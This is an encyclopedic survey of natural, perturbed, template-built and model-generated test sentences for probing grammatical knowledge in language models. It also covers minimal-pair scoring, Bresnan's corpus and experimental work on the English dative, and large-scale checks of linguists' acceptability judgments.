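# Natural versus synthetic test data for evaluating linguistic knowledge in language models

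## Attested, constructed and machine-generated test sentences

Researchers use natural and synthetic sentences to test what a person or a computer program knows about the grammar of a language. Natural sentences are ones that people produced for their own purposes, such as in a newspaper or a telephone call. Synthetic sentences are ones that a researcher or a program made up. Linguists and computational linguists have argued for decades over which kind gives better evidence. Earlier disputes were about human speakers and parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The current dispute is about language models, which learn from a large body of text how probable each word is after the words before it.

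An *attested sentence* is one that someone produced for a purpose other than the test. The linguist Joan Bresnan calls such sentences "wild data". A *constructed sentence* is one that a linguist, a template or a program made for the test. Samo and Merlo (2026) observe in *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data* that the word *synthetic*, once used for examples that experimenters devise, now also covers the output of language models, so it helps to check which of the two a researcher means.

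A *test corpus* is a body of attested text used to try out a system. A *test suite* is a systematic list of constructed sentences, usually sorted by grammatical phenomenon. Balkan, Arnold and Meijer drew this distinction in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing* (1993), at the start of a project that built such suites for parsers and grammar checkers. A suite can also include *negative data*, examples intended to be ungrammatical, such as their \**those heavy book*, where the asterisk marks ungrammaticality.

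### Knowledge of grammar and other kinds of knowledge

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but grammatical, and tests of linguistic knowledge assess only the grammar. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025), a benchmark of agreement in 101 languages, calls knowledge of grammar formal competence and distinguishes it from functional competence, which includes world knowledge and understanding texts. A model can translate or summarize well for many reasons at once, so its success does not show which constructions it has mastered.

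Perplexity, the usual overall score for a language model, has the same weakness. It measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, where most words follow from their neighbours or the topic. Difficult cases are rare, so failures on them have little effect on the average. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, cite a comparison in which the model with somewhat better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement. Researchers who want to study such cases have to search for examples or construct them.

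An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject, taking *-s* when the subject is third-person singular. When the subject is next to the verb, a program can get this right by remembering which words tend to appear side by side. The test becomes informative when another noun comes between them, as in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, where the verb must agree with *keys* although *cabinet* is nearer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) use the term *attractor* for an intervening noun that differs in number from the subject.

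### Grammaticality, acceptability and probability

A sentence is *grammatical* if the rules of the language allow it. Its *acceptability* is how natural or well formed speakers judge it to be, which is a matter of degree. The two often differ. \**The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical because its subject, *key*, is singular and its verb is plural. Yet readers get through *are* faster in this sentence than in \**The key to the cabinet are on the table*, which is just as ungrammatical. *Feature overwriting as a finite mixture process* (2017) reviews explanations of this "illusion of grammaticality". Reading speed is not an acceptability judgment, but it shows how easily readers miss the error. Conversely, *The key the tenant the landlord sued lost is brass* is grammatical, but hardly anyone would accept it at first reading.

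Nobody can observe grammaticality directly. Linguists infer it from judgments, and judgments also vary with how plausible the meaning is.

The third notion, *probability*, is what a language model assigns to a string of words. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use the sentence about the key and the cabinets to show how much probability can differ from grammaticality. People often make the mistake in that sentence, so it is more likely to appear in real text than a grammatical sentence with an unusual message, such as one about a key too rusty to enter its keyhole. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge as other influences on probability.

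The classic example is *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, which Noam Chomsky offered in 1957 as a sentence that was grammatical although nobody would ever have said it. After decades of quotation it is no longer improbable, so Futrell (2026) tested the older model GPT-2 on a new variant. GPT-2 gave *Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily* a probability of about 2<sup>−90</sup> and the same words in reverse order about 2<sup>−93</sup>, which makes the grammatical order about eight times as probable. In a second comparison, it gave \**Snails died the old* about 2<sup>−49</sup> and *The ancient crustaceans expired* about 2<sup>−55</sup>, so the ungrammatical string was about 64 times as probable as the grammatical one. The two strings in this comparison use different words, and the rare words in the grammatical string lowered its probability more than bad grammar lowered that of the other.

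### From a Wikipedia sentence to a machine's

Test sentences range from natural to synthetic, depending on how much of the sentence was produced by a person trying to communicate something.

Linzen and colleagues found the natural test sentence *The length of the forewings is 12-13* in Wikipedia. Its writer was describing an insect and presumably not thinking about attractors. The sentence is missing the unit of measurement, the kind of flaw that comes with natural text.

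A *perturbed sentence* is an attested sentence altered in one place to make it ungrammatical, for example by changing *is* to *are*. Jumelet and colleagues automate this step with treebanks, which are corpora annotated for grammatical structure. Their program finds a subject and its verb in Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks in many languages, and replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender. Wang and colleagues used a cruder method, randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling words in 50,000 sentences from a treebank and old books. Random changes sometimes leave a sentence grammatical. When they had a language model check a sample of 5,000 pairs, it classified 93.72% of the altered sentences as ungrammatical, so about one in sixteen may still be grammatical. Using a language model instead of human judges for such checks is called *LLM validation*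 (LLM stands for large language model).

A *nonce sentence* keeps the grammatical structure of an attested sentence but not its meaning. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) took treebank sentences and replaced every noun, verb and other content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, keeping words like *it*, *the* and *for*. A sentence beginning *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The last verb must still agree with *it*, but the model can no longer rely on information about what sort of thing presents a case or states a view.

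With a *template*, the researcher also writes the sentence pattern, and a program fills its slots from word lists. Marvin and Linzen produced *The farmer near the parents smiles* this way, along with some 350,000 pairs of sentences. They kept separate lists for living and lifeless subjects to avoid sentences in which, for example, an apple laughs. Researchers still use this method. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a template with an adjective, a subject, up to three attractors and a verb. The researchers drew 2,800 pairs from it, then ran the same pairs with the invented noun *wug* or *wugs* as the subject.

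Linguists also write examples one at a time, such as *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. The sentence is short and uses common words, and its only difficulty is the one it was written to show. Variants of it have appeared in one paper after another since a 1991 study by Bock and Miller, so they may well be in the training data of a language model trained on research papers.

Finally, language models can write test sentences. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to write them for rare words. One is *The strategist that can be trusted, analyzes*. A second sentence has *strategists* and *analyze*, and swapping the two nouns produces the ungrammatical versions. The comma before the verb is odd English, but the abrupt ending is deliberate. The researchers usually cut a sentence after the word that shows agreement so that later words don't give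 away the answer. Machine-written sentences can also resemble one another. Samo and Merlo asked two chatbots from different companies to illustrate the Italian verb *cantare*, "to sing", without an object, and both answered that Maria sings in the shower every morning. An example of the same verb from an Italian treebank is about whether a Hungarian soprano who had fallen ill would be able to sing Violetta.

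The order of the last few steps is open to dispute, because a sentence written by a linguist or a chatbot may well sound more like ordinary speech than one built from a template. The scale sorts sentences by where they come from, not how lifelike they are.

### Scoring a minimal pair

Most tests of language models present sentences in pairs. A *minimal pair* consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark generated from templates, consists entirely of such pairs. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Guessing would yield 50%.

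The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add. The *log-probability* of a sentence *s* with words w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub> is

LP(s) = log p(w<sub>1</sub>) + log p(w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(w<sub>n</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>n−1</sub>),

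where the upright bar means "given". The model is right about a pair if LP(good) > LP(bad). Take *The farmer near the parents smiles* and its partner with *smile*. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10.

| Word | Invented probability, given the words before | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −1 |
| farmer | 0.0001 | −4 |
| near | 0.001 | −3 |
| the | 0.1 | −1 |
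| parents | 0.0001 | −4 |
| smiles (good) | 0.0001 | −4 |
| smile (bad) | 0.00002 | −4.7 |

The good sentence has a base-10 log probability of −17 and the bad one −17.7, so each has a probability of at most 1 in 10^17. The first five words contribute −13 to both scores, so the difference of 0.7 comes entirely from the verb. It means that the good sentence is five times as probable as the bad one. If *farmer* were replaced with *taxidermist*, and *taxidermist* were a hundred times rarer with nothing else changed, both scores would drop by 2, to −19 and −19.7, and the difference would still be 0.7.

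Without pairs, the same figures would be misleading, because the ungrammatical farmer sentence scores higher (−17.7) than the grammatical taxidermist sentence (−19). Marvin and Linzen note that no cut-off could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. The probabilities of all sentences add up to no more than one, so only a finite number of sentences can have a probability above any given cut-off, but a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

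In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) formalised this reasoning. In their model, a writer usually expresses a message *m* correctly but makes an error with a small probability ε. Under some simplifying assumptions, the grammatical sentence has a log-probability of about log P(m), and its ungrammatical partner has one of about log P(m) + log ε + log A. They treat A as a constant, although it depends on how many different errors are possible and how likely the neighbouring messages are. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels log P(m), the part that has to do with the world.

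They tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time with any of five scoring methods.

The cancellation works only if the two sentences share a message. GPT-2 gives \**The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, although they differ by only one letter. The Earth has one moon, and the model's training text reflects that. Comparing *The moon emerges* with \**The moon emerge* avoids this problem because both sentences are about one moon.

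Some researchers reject comparing probabilities within sentence pairs altogether. Leivada and colleagues object that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a partner for it, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from them. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that semantically odd sentences received even lower probabilities than ungrammatical ones. This is evidence against using a sentence's probability alone to judge whether it is grammatical. It is weaker evidence against comparing sentences with the same meaning, since any oddity affects both equally. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it understands the question. Li and Kim found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences produce measurably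 different internal states in 25 models, but measuring these states requires access to the model's workings. Comparing probabilities within pairs remains the most common method.

Some tests compare only the probabilities of the critical word, as Gulordava and colleagues did with *finds* and *find*. Pairs like *No students have ever lived here* and \**Most students have ever lived here* require comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, because the sentences differ at the first word but the error appears only at *ever*. Both methods require someone to decide which sentence is acceptable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that templates and generators produce some pairs in which native speakers do not perceive the intended contrast.

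The scoring method is the same wherever the sentences come from. When the two kinds of sentence produce different results, the two sides disagree about whether to trust sentences that isolate the linguistic rule being tested or sentences that people actually produced, where the rule is mixed with everything else they wanted to say.

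## Invented examples and recorded speech in the study of the English dative

Joan Bresnan, who took her doctorate under Noam Chomsky and later turned to recorded speech, has worked on both sides of this dispute. In *Linguistics: The Garden and the Bush* (2016), a lecture about her career, she described two ways of working. In the garden, linguists analyse "cultivated" data, which they make up or elicit, and state their findings as rules and tree diagrams. In the bush, they collect "wild" data and state their findings as probabilities. Her studies of the English dative, the choice between *give them cheques* and *give cheques to people*, used both kinds of data.

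### The case against corpora

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky defined a language as a set of sentences, and the linguist's aim as separating grammatical strings of words from ungrammatical ones. A corpus cannot settle which strings are grammatical, because it is a finite and partly accidental sample, whereas speakers can produce and understand any number of new sentences. Word frequencies cannot settle it either. A speaker may never have come across *whale* or *of* after *I saw a fragile*, yet knows at once that only *whale* can follow. Chomsky therefore rejected the idea, which he found in Charles Hockett's work, that linguists call a sentence impossible when it is merely very improbable. He proposed building a grammar from sentences whose status is clear and using it to classify the doubtful ones.

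*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) added the distinction between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and *performance*, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Memory, attention and mistakes also affect performance, so recordings of natural speech are full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky considered competence the subject of linguistics. In 1964 he called a corpus "almost useless, as it stands" for any but the most superficial analysis. In 1962 he had complained that natural corpora are skewed because people avoid some sentences as obvious, false or impolite, a remark that Sasaki (2004) quoted on a mailing list for corpus linguists.

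The objection to corpora that matters most for testing is that they contain no negative data. In a mailing-list exchange that Mills (2001) continued, Mike Maxwell offered *Whose did you find book?* as a string that English speakers understand but reject. If a corpus lacks that string, we can't tell from the corpus whether the grammar forbids it or nobody had occasion to say it. Anatol Stefanowitsch, who defends corpora in *Arguments against corpus data*, gives an example of a construction that British speakers use but the hundred-million-word British National Corpus lacks. It occurs in a line from a Billy Bragg song, *It doesn't matter the colour of the car*, and a web search finds more examples. A linguist who relied on the British National Corpus might conclude that the construction does not exist.

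Stefanowitsch answers the other objections by comparison with physics. Physicists looking for gravitational waves also record a signal mixed with disturbances, and they identify and subtract the disturbances instead of giving up on observation. He also argues that every science generalises from incomplete data, and that if competence did not show in what people say, it would be hard to explain what they need it for. These are good answers to the complaints about errors and finite size, but they are less effective on negative data, since the absence of a form means something only if the form would otherwise have turned up fairly often.

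### The case against introspection

William Labov, who studied everyday speech, objected to the way linguists obtained their judgments. In *Some Observations on the Foundation of Linguistics*, he pointed out that the speaker is often the theorist, so one person produces the theory and the data at the same time. In *Some principles of linguistic methodology* (1972), he began with linguists' trouble agreeing with one another and recommended observing everyday speech as the most systematic basis for theory, though he granted that such data were the hardest to get. Rickford (1987) wrote in *The Haves and Have Nots* that linguists who survey speech communities also distrust what people report about their language, because it often differs from what an observer hears them say. Chomsky had conceded in *Aspects* that speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong.

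A linguist's theory can also bias their judgment of an example. In *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics* (2010), Steven Abney describes what a linguist can do when an example goes against the theory: blame performance, soften "not very good" to "not really bad", or change the words and the context until the sentence sounds the way the theory predicts. Abney objects to this procedure because a prediction is only tested if the person making it does not yet know the result, and a linguist who composes an example and then judges it usually does.

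Geoffrey Sampson objected that linguists invent too narrow a range of sentences. He noted down the examples that speakers at a 1983 computational linguistics conference in Pisa used to show what their software could handle, including *The man with the telescope and the umbrella kicked the ball*. In *Reflections of a dendrographer* (2003), he compared them with recorded British conversation, in which a man complains about his razor that "when I come to clean it there weren't a bloody blade in". Edited prose was tidier but still had sentences like *Sing slightly flat*, in which *flat* looks like an adjective but works as an adverb. Sampson also found that in real text something nearly always follows a verb like *slept*, although textbooks gave *the lazy child slept* as a basic sentence type.

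Sampson also counted the different noun phrase structures in a small annotated sample. If the pattern he found continued beyond the sample, about one noun phrase in a hundred would have a structure that occurs no more than once in 3.5 million words. Linguists' invented examples would miss some of these structures, and so would a corpus of ordinary size.

Charles Fillmore, a linguist who worked with both kinds of data, wrote in a 1992 essay that the armchair linguist and the corpus linguist should, where possible, be the same person. He had never seen a corpus large enough to cover everything he wanted to know about English, but every corpus he had examined, however small, had taught him something he could not have found out otherwise.

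### Two ways to give someone something

English speakers can say *Susan gave the children toys*, the *double object* form, or *Susan gave toys to the children*, the *prepositional* form. The children are the *recipient* and the toys are the *theme*. Both forms can occur within seconds of each other, as in an exchange that Bresnan quotes. One person asks, "Why not just give them cheques?" and the other replies, "You can't give cheques to people."

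In an influential account that built on earlier work, Steven Pinker and colleagues explained the choice between the two forms by meaning. The double object form expresses a change of possession, and the prepositional form expresses movement towards someone. Their evidence was judgments on constructed sentences. On this account, \**That movie gave the creeps to me* is bad because giving someone the creeps involves no movement, and \**I pushed John the box* is bad because *push*, like *drag*, *carry* and *lower*, describes a manner of moving something.

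In *Predicting the dative alternation*, Bresnan, Cueni and colleagues (2007) searched the web for the supposedly ungrammatical forms and found them. One writer thought that certain stories would "give the creeps to people whose idea of heaven is a world" without religion. On a poker site, a player "pushed him the chips", and in a piece of fiction, a tiny robot servant "dragged him a can of beer". Pinker and colleagues had already noticed scattered counterexamples like these, so the question was whether they were more than slips.

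Bresnan and colleagues argued that these sentences should be taken seriously because they sound natural in context and follow known principles of word order. English speakers tend to put long phrases last, which favours *the creeps* before a lengthy description of the people who get them. They also tend to mention first what the listener already knows about, usually with a pronoun. *Dragged him a can of beer* follows this tendency, while the constructed *He dragged a guest a can of beer* does not and sounds much worse. A linguist who makes up a test sentence has no previous conversation for a pronoun to refer to, and so uses *John* or *a guest* instead.

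### Predicting the choice in telephone calls

To measure these tendencies, the researchers took all 2,360 relevant dative sentences from Switchboard, a three-million-word collection of recorded American telephone calls. They annotated each sentence by hand for fourteen properties, including whether the recipient and the theme were pronouns or nouns, definite (*the toys*) or indefinite (*some toys*), and already known from the conversation or new. They also noted whether the recipient was animate and how the two phrases compared in length.

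The properties overlap. Pronouns are short and definite, and they usually refer to people already under discussion. One theory held that length was behind all of it, because short phrases are easier to process early. The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Each property adds a fixed amount to a score *x*, and the probability of the prepositional form is

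P(prepositional) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>),

where e is about 2.718. A score of zero means an even chance, a positive score favours *give cheques to people*, and a negative one favours *give people cheques*. The table applies the published figures to the two cheque sentences, treating *people* as new and the second mention of *cheques* as known. It leaves out the influence of earlier datives in the same conversation.

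| Contribution to the score | *give them cheques* | *give cheques to people* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, for a verb of transfer | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Recipient is third person and plural | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Recipient is new | 0 | 0.99 |
| Recipient is a noun | 0 | 1.20 |
| Recipient is indefinite | 0 | 0.85 |
| Theme is new | −1.10 | 0 |
| Theme is an indefinite plural noun | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Score | −0.84 | 3.30 |
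| Probability of the prepositional form | 30% | 96% |

The formula favours the form each speaker used, although both sentences have the same verb and theme. The sentences differ in how they express the recipient and in what has already been mentioned.

The effects of animacy, definiteness, pronouns and prior mention all remained when length was held constant, so length alone does not explain the choice. The researchers fitted the model to 2,000 randomly chosen sentences, tested it on the other 360, and repeated this 100 times. It predicted 92% of the choices correctly. Always guessing the double object, the more common form, would have been correct 79% of the time.

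The results might still have reflected the biases of particular verbs, because *give* alone accounts for at least half of the sentences. But the main effects remained in a version of the model that allowed each sense of each verb its own bias, which reached 94% accuracy. All else being equal, the odds of the prepositional form were more than five times as high for a noun recipient as for a pronoun.

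Frederick Newmeyer had raised a different objection. He doubted that the usage of strangers from many communities could reveal the grammar in one person's head. Bresnan and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data from 424 speakers, including or excluding all of a speaker's sentences together, and the effects held. This rules out the possibility that a few talkative people produced the pattern. It does not fully answer Newmeyer's objection, because a pattern across a population need not exist in each member, and checking whether it does requires testing people individually.

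The researchers also annotated 905 datives from the *Wall Street Journal*, of which 62% had the double object form. A single model fitted to both collections predicted 79% for the telephone calls and 63% for the newspaper, so the gap does not necessarily show that frequencies depend on the occasion and not on grammar. In the calls, pronoun recipients such as *you*, *me* and *them* outnumbered nouns almost four to one, while in the newspaper nouns outnumbered pronouns five to one. Each factor had about the same strength in speech and print, though print showed a slight extra preference for the prepositional form.

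### Asking speakers

All of this concerns verbs that everyone agrees can take both forms. The researchers excluded from the Switchboard sample any verb for which they could not find at least five web examples of each form. The 94% figure is therefore not evidence about whether *push him the chips* is grammatical. Bresnan addressed that question, and Newmeyer's, in two experiments reported in *Is syntactic knowledge probabilistic?* (2007).

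In one experiment, nineteen Stanford students read thirty passages from the telephone calls. Each ended in a dative, shown both as the speaker had said it and in an alternative form that Bresnan had constructed. In one passage, a man says he had to build something to house a pony that his brother-in-law had brought in a trailer, "because he brought the pony to my children" or "because he brought my children the pony". The students divided 100 points between the two versions according to how natural each sounded. Bresnan chose passages from across the model's range of predicted probabilities, including many where the model rated the two forms about equally likely.

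The ratings rose roughly in line with the model's probabilities. Each of the nineteen students gave the prepositional form more points, on average, in the passages where its predicted probability was highest than in those where it was lowest. Individual students preferred the original speaker's version in 63% to 87% of the passages, with an average of 76%. Always choosing the double object would have matched the speaker in 57%. This answers Newmeyer better than the resampling did, because the pattern appears in each person separately. Bresnan later reported similar results when participants guessed what the speaker had said, and when the participants spoke other varieties of English.

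The other experiment used eight verbs that linguists had reported as impossible with a double object: *whisper*, *mutter*, *mumble*, *yell*, *carry*, *push*, *drag* and *lower*. It compared them with six that uncontroversially allow it, such as *text* and *toss*. The linguists' own examples, like \**Susan whispered Rachel the news*, mostly had a noun as recipient. In the Switchboard calls, double objects with a pronoun recipient outnumber those with a noun by 1,530 to 178, so the linguists' examples mostly combined a doubtful verb with an unusual context. Bresnan found *whisper me the answer* and *whisper the password to the fat lady* on the web, but linguists tended to construct examples with the improbable arrangement of *whisper the fat lady the answer*.

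Twenty students divided 100 points as before. The table gives the points for the double object form calculated from Bresnan's regression, leaving out a small rise in scores during the questionnaire.

| Verbs | Noun recipient (*the fat lady*) | Pronoun recipient (*me*) |
|---|---|---|
| *whisper, mutter, mumble, yell* (reportedly impossible) | 14.5 | 28.4 |
| *carry, push, drag, lower* (reportedly impossible) | 21.4 | 35.3 |
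| *phone, text, IM* (accepted) | 26.3 | 40.2 |
| *flip, throw, toss* (accepted) | 31.4 | 45.3 |

Changing the recipient from a noun to a pronoun raised ratings by about 14 points, roughly as much as changing from a supposedly ungrammatical verb to a supposedly grammatical one. The supposedly ungrammatical verbs with a pronoun therefore scored about as well as the supposedly grammatical verbs with a noun. Bresnan said in her 2016 lecture that participants rated the former higher, but the original analysis found no significant difference. Even equal ratings give no support for marking *whisper me the answer* with an asterisk while accepting *toss the visitor the ball*.

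However, the forbidden verbs scored lower than the permitted ones with the same kind of recipient, so the linguists had noticed a real difference, even if they drew the line too sharply. All the estimates for the forbidden verbs were below 50, so the students on the whole still preferred phrasings like *whisper the answer to me*.

### Improbable or impossible?

Bresnan concluded that intuitions of ungrammaticality "may merely reflect our implicit knowledge of what is highly improbable". This resembles the view Chomsky dismissed in 1957, but his "fragile whale" example does not refute it, because he was arguing about the frequency of particular strings of words. Bresnan's probabilities attach to general properties, such as being a pronoun or having been mentioned before, so they can apply to a sentence nobody has ever said. In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky allowed that there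 might be a subtler relation between statistics and grammar, though he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws.

The dative is also a favourable case for Bresnan's claim, because both forms are ordinary English patterns and the dispute is only about which verbs fit into them. Reports of ungrammaticality were exaggerated for *whisper* and *push*, but this does not show that *Whose did you find book?* is merely improbable.

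Defenders of introspection also reply that a sentence can appear on the web without being grammatical. The writer may have made a mistake, may not be a native speaker, or may be joking. Maxwell's favourite example was *They disappeared him*, from the novel *Catch-22*, where a character remarks that it isn't English. Readers understand the phrase and enjoy it because it breaks a rule, yet a search program would count it as a transitive use of *disappear*. The regularity of the dative examples helps to answer this objection, but it doesn't prove that they are grammatical, since people also make regular mistakes, such as *the key to the cabinets are*.

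Someone has to judge a sentence to determine whether it is unusual or faulty. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) stress that such a judgment is a reported perception and not a direct view of the speaker's grammar. On this view, a judgment task is an experiment in which the researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest constant and records the response. Levelt (1972) thought linguistic intuitions were psychologically unreliable and advised linguists to have people compare sentences instead of judging each one good or bad. Bresnan's division of 100 points is such a comparison, but its scores can be ambiguous. A score of 28 points for *whisper me the answer* could mean that the sentence is grammatical but second best, or that it is slightly wrong and easy to forgive.

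Bresnan could not have run either experiment on attested sentences alone, because every passage needed a second version that nobody had said. For the forbidden verbs, her web samples contained no double objects with a noun recipient, so she constructed *whisper the fat lady the password* herself. As a result, nearly all the sentences in the probable arrangement came from real writers and nearly all those in the improbable one came from Bresnan, who placed each of hers in a passage written for the other form. She acknowledged the problem, checked whether the ratings depended on what the passage had already mentioned or on an earlier dative in it, and found no effect. She also noted that a larger study could vary the passage and the sentence separately.

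## Linguists' own judgments tested on large groups of speakers

The eight verbs in Bresnan's second experiment are a tiny part of what linguists have called ungrammatical. Linguists put an asterisk on the constructed examples they judge ungrammatical and leave the others unmarked. Other linguists build theories on these labels, and tests of language models use them as the correct answers. Since about 2010, researchers have checked hundreds of these labels by asking large groups of speakers who do not know what the theory predicts to judge the examples.

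### One linguist, one sentence

Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, complained that the evidence for a claim about syntax is often a single sentence or pair of sentences, which the researcher judges, perhaps after asking a few colleagues. With only one pair, the difference may come from the particular words rather than the construction. They shared Labov's and Abney's worry about judges who know what the theory predicts, and extended it to the colleagues a linguist consults. A colleague who understands the hypothesis may rely on it when a sentence is hard to judge, or may respond to small signs of approval from the person asking. In a longer article, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), they added that the preceding context can affect a judgment.

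Gibson and Fedorenko's main example is questions with several question words. English speakers accept *Who bought what?* but not \**What did who buy?* Linguists had reported that adding a third question word, as in *What did who buy where?*, improves the bad version, and had proposed several theories to explain why. When experimenters asked untrained speakers to rate such questions, the third question word made no difference. Gibson and Fedorenko also mention a questionable judgment from Gibson's doctoral thesis.

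Culicover and Jackendoff (2010), in *Quantitative methods alone are not enough*, agreed that linguists' judgments are open to bias but argued that this experiment lacked a control. It compared phrases like *what who carried* and *what who carried when*. The second has an extra question word, but it is also longer and mentions a time. A proper comparison would include *what who carried last week*, which they judge worse than either. If they are right, the third question word does make the phrase more acceptable when both phrases mention a time. Their point about the design is sound, but their evidence is again two linguists' opinion of their own example.

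Culicover and Jackendoff also argued that some intuitions need no survey. Anyone who looks at the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, sees it flip between two orientations. Such drawings do not occur in nature, but psychologists learned a great deal from them. Culicover and Jackendoff doubted that the questions with three question words would occur in a corpus either. They wrote that requiring an experiment for every judgment would "cripple linguistic investigation", especially for languages whose speakers are hard to reach. Gibson, in *unhappiness*, a mailing-list discussion, pointed out that fifty people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, would judge fifty items within hours for about a dollar each. That helps more with English than with languages whose speakers are hard to reach.

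### A textbook and a journal

A few failed judgments picked by critics cannot show how often linguists' judgments fail. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, therefore tested all 469 distinct US English data points in a popular textbook, David Adger's *Core Syntax*, on 440 untrained participants. One task asked for a yes or no, and the other used magnitude estimation, in which participants rate a sentence as a multiple of a reference sentence. Under three kinds of statistical analysis, the participants and the textbook disagreed on at most 2% of the data points. Because the study covered the whole set, the choice of examples adds no sampling error.

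Textbooks mostly teach facts that linguists settled long ago. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) took material still in dispute from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax. They estimated that its articles from 2001 to 2010 contained about 3,635 data points from US English. About 1,743 of these, or 48%, required an ordinary judgment of how acceptable a sentence is. The study left out the others, most of which concern what a sentence can mean or whom a pronoun can refer to.

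The researchers randomly drew 150 sentences that the journal's authors had marked with an asterisk or a question mark, and paired each with a more acceptable counterpart. The articles supplied 119 of the counterparts, and the researchers wrote the other 31. They then varied the words to make eight versions of each pair, which addresses the complaint about relying on single sentences. They recruited 936 people on Mechanical Turk, 312 for each of three tasks: magnitude estimation, rating on a scale from 1 to 7, and a forced choice between the two sentences of a pair. Each person saw a third of the material.

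One pair was a duplicate, which left 149 pairs, or 298 sentence types. (The published abstract gives 296.) The table shows how many pairs had results that matched the judgments published in the journal. The last column counts only differences that were statistically significant in an analysis that allows for variation among both people and versions of a sentence.

| Task | Average result agrees with the journal | Significant difference agrees with the journal |
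|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 99% | 85% |
| Scale from 1 to 7 | 97% | 87% |
| Forced choice | 97% | 95% |

Sprouse and colleagues considered the 95% for forced choice the best estimate. People notice smaller differences when they compare two sentences directly than when they rate them separately, and linguists also usually work by comparison. Because the figure comes from a random sample, it has a margin of error of between five and six percentage points, so the rate for all 1,743 data points could be as low as about 89%.

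To judge whether 95% is high, the researchers noted that experimental psychologists tolerate a 5% risk of error in significance tests. The comparison is loose, because that 5% is the rate of false alarms when there is no real difference, not the share of published findings that are wrong. The researchers did not suggest that linguists should be satisfied with 5%.

### The pairs that failed

In the forced-choice task, eight of the 149 pairs failed. In four of them, participants significantly preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse. A 2004 article, for example, accepted *There is likely to appear a man* and rejected \**There is likely a man to appear*, but participants preferred the rejected sentence in all three tasks. In the other four pairs, they had no clear preference in the expected direction. They were indifferent, for example, between *What did you give to whom?*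 and \**To whom did you give what?*

The linguists may still be right despite these results. Participants who see a sentence only in writing may miss the intended intonation and misread it. Frederick Newmeyer has suggested that professional linguists are better at telling bad grammar from an implausible meaning or a rare word. Even when linguists and participants agree, the label could be wrong, because both groups could be reacting to something other than grammar. Sprouse and colleagues stress that their rates do not establish which method is better. They also dispute the idea that linguists consult nobody else. In their experience, linguists test more sentences on more people than the critics suppose, but nobody knows how many, because linguists seldom describe in their articles how they collected the judgments.

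The effect of a wrong label also depends on the example's role in the argument. Colin Phillips had marked *Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did in the basement* as nearly unacceptable, but participants preferred it to its supposedly acceptable counterpart. Phillips told the researchers that this result could strengthen his article's main analysis, because the pair had complicated it. In another article, a single reversed pair could remove the main evidence.

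An overall failure rate can hide a higher rate among the less obvious examples because it gives every example the same weight. Linzen and Oseki (2018) point out in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* that many published examples are beyond dispute. For instance, Adger's textbook includes \**The bear snuffleds* to show that English past-tense verbs do not agree with their subjects, and the sample from *Linguistic Inquiry* includes \**Each other like Wallace and Greg*. If, for illustration, four-fifths of a sample were this obvious and never failed, an overall failure rate of 5% would mean that a quarter of the remaining examples had failed.

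*SNAP Judgments* (2016) supports the view that contrasts differ greatly in strength. It tested 100 pairs from the same ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry* as the earlier study and found a continuum from very large differences to small or nonexistent ones. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists it as a successful replication of that study.

### Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese

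Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese respectively, each searched the literature on their language for contrasts they found questionable, and chose fourteen. They added four obvious contrasts per language as a check. Volunteers recruited through Facebook, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, rated the sentences from 1 to 7.

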